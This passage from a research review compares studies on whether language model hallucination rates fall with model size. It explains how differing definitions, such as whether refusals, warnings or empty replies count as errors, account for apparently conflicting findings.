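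Comparisons within model families give mixed results. Dasu and colleagues emphasize gpt-oss, whose versions with 21 and 117 billion parameters both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. But Qwen2.5-Coder's rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. Those two versions were from the same year and were both rounded to 4 bits. So the gpt-oss result doesn't show that size generally has no effect.

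The comparison between models also depends on whether a warning excuses an error. The three models with the lowest rates hallucinated on about 26% of requests, and 29% of those hallucinated responses contained a warning. The two oldest models hallucinated on about 87%, and only 4% of those responses contained one. If warnings excused errors, as they would under Kim and colleagues' definition, the rates would fall to about 19% and 84%, which would widen the gap between the two groups. However, human labels agreed with the automated judge on this kind of detail only 67% of the time.

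Definitions also differ on whether an empty reply can be a hallucination. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, used up its token allowance without answering on 28 of the 361 solvable and impossible requests. Dasu and colleagues counted an empty reply to an impossible request as a hallucination because the user receives nothing useful. This added about 5 percentage points to the model's hallucination rate, which at 23% was still the lowest. A definition that requires a false statement would exclude empty replies.

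A model that refused everything would also have a low rate, so the researchers added 91 similar requests that a model could fulfill. Together, the models refused these in only 1 of 1,547 responses. The low rates therefore reflect some ability to tell possible requests from impossible ones.

Two other tests with nonexistent subjects show no steady improvement with size. In *PhantomBench* (2026), Qwen 3 models generally got better at declining questions about made-up concepts as size increased to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did much worse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also did much worse than smaller versions.

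*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gave models documents and asked them about things that don't exist. At each model's best settings, Llama 3.1 made up an answer 40% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. GLM 4.5, from another family, did so 1.2% of the time, so model family mattered more than size.

Smith and colleagues tested the same three sizes of Llama 3.1, which scored 0.32, 0.61 and 0.64. The 70-billion-parameter version was far better than the smallest at recalling references but worse at declining to invent an answer. Anyone claiming that it hallucinates more or less than the smallest would need to specify which ability they mean.

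### Errors later in an answer

*Reliability Scales Inversely* begins with the claim that bigger language models are less reliable. Chakrabarti had models write long answers and checked whether evidence supported each claim. He then estimated the rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and its relative increase by the end.

On one set of questions, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters got 63.0% of claims wrong at the start of its answers. That rate rose by 13.9%, to about 72%, by the end. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the rate rose by 152.8%, from 11.1% to about 28%. The large model's answers get worse faster, but even its last claims are wrong less than half as often as the small model's.

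Over whole answers, evidence supported 37.1% of the small model's claims and 75.2% of the large one's. The title is therefore misleading if "reliability" means the chance that a claim is true. The result still matters to someone deciding how long an answer to request, because accuracy at the beginning of an answer poorly predicts accuracy at the end. The share of supported claims also didn't always rise with model size. On two other sets of questions, it was slightly lower for the model with 32 billion parameters than for the one with 14 billion.

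### The studies compared

The table lists the main studies that bear on size.

| Study | Reference | Exposure | Refusals | Measure of scale | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hron and colleagues | training triplets | every fact seen once per epoch | models always answered | parameters, epochs, triplets | fewer errors with more parameters or epochs, more with more triplets |
| Lu and colleagues | training table or Wikidata | every fact seen repeatedly | no option to refuse | parameters, epochs | fact capacity grows linearly with parameters |
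| Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) | invented biographies | 100 or 1,000 exposures | not applicable, since the measure is probabilities | parameters | about 1 or 2 bits per parameter |
| Kandpal and colleagues | answers to trivia questions | count of documents naming subject and answer | earn nothing | parameters, relevant documents | more right answers with more of either |
| HalluLens | a section of Wikipedia | presumed, because developers probably use Wikipedia | counted separately | no controlled comparison of sizes | GPT-4o wrong on 45% of the questions it attempted |
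| Kalai and colleagues (singleton bound) | the one correct answer | includes facts missing from the data | not errors | bound holds for any size | minimum error rate close to the singleton rate |
| Lin and colleagues (TruthfulQA) | literal truth | not checked | count as truthful | parameters | larger models less truthful in 2021 |
| Jackson and colleagues (AA-Omniscience) | answer key | not checked | lower the hallucination rate | many models, some of undisclosed size | a very small model later had the lowest rate |
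| Smith and colleagues | publication records | estimated from works on the topic | prompt left no room for them | parameters | better references with size and topic frequency |
| Li | answer key | estimated from obscurity | earn nothing | parameters | more right answers with size |
| Dasu and colleagues | theorems and software registries | the requested thing doesn't exist | correct | parameters | large improvement on impossible tasks, little on invented packages |
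| Chakrabarti | evidence for each claim | not checked | contain no claim to check | parameters | fewer unsupported claims, but a steeper rise within an answer |

Several of the apparent conflicts between studies come from their different definitions of hallucination. Hron and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors, while Lin and colleagues found that larger models were less truthful. Only Lin and colleagues counted superstitions copied from the training text as errors, so a model that reproduces that text more faithfully can do better on Hron's test and worse on Lin's.

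The capacity results don't conflict with the singleton bound either, because the bound concerns missing facts, which extra parameters can't supply.

The very small model with the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience presumably achieved it by declining to answer. It would almost certainly rank far below the large models on the share of right answers, so its low rate isn't evidence against the benefits of size. Chakrabarti's result no longer seems to conflict with the other findings once the rise in hallucination within an answer is considered separately from the overall rate.

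Different definitions can't explain the disagreement about nonexistent things. Dasu and colleagues, *PhantomBench* and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* all treat declining to answer as correct, yet Dasu and colleagues found a modest improvement with size, while the other two found large models that did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Different definitions also can't explain why Llama 3.1 got worse and then better on a single test.

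Later training is a plausible cause, because it can teach a model either to admit ignorance or to be as helpful as possible, and developers may not train every size in the same way. None of these studies can separate its effect from that of size. To do so, a study would need to compare models of several sizes that had the same training text and later training, and test them on both facts in that text and invented ones.
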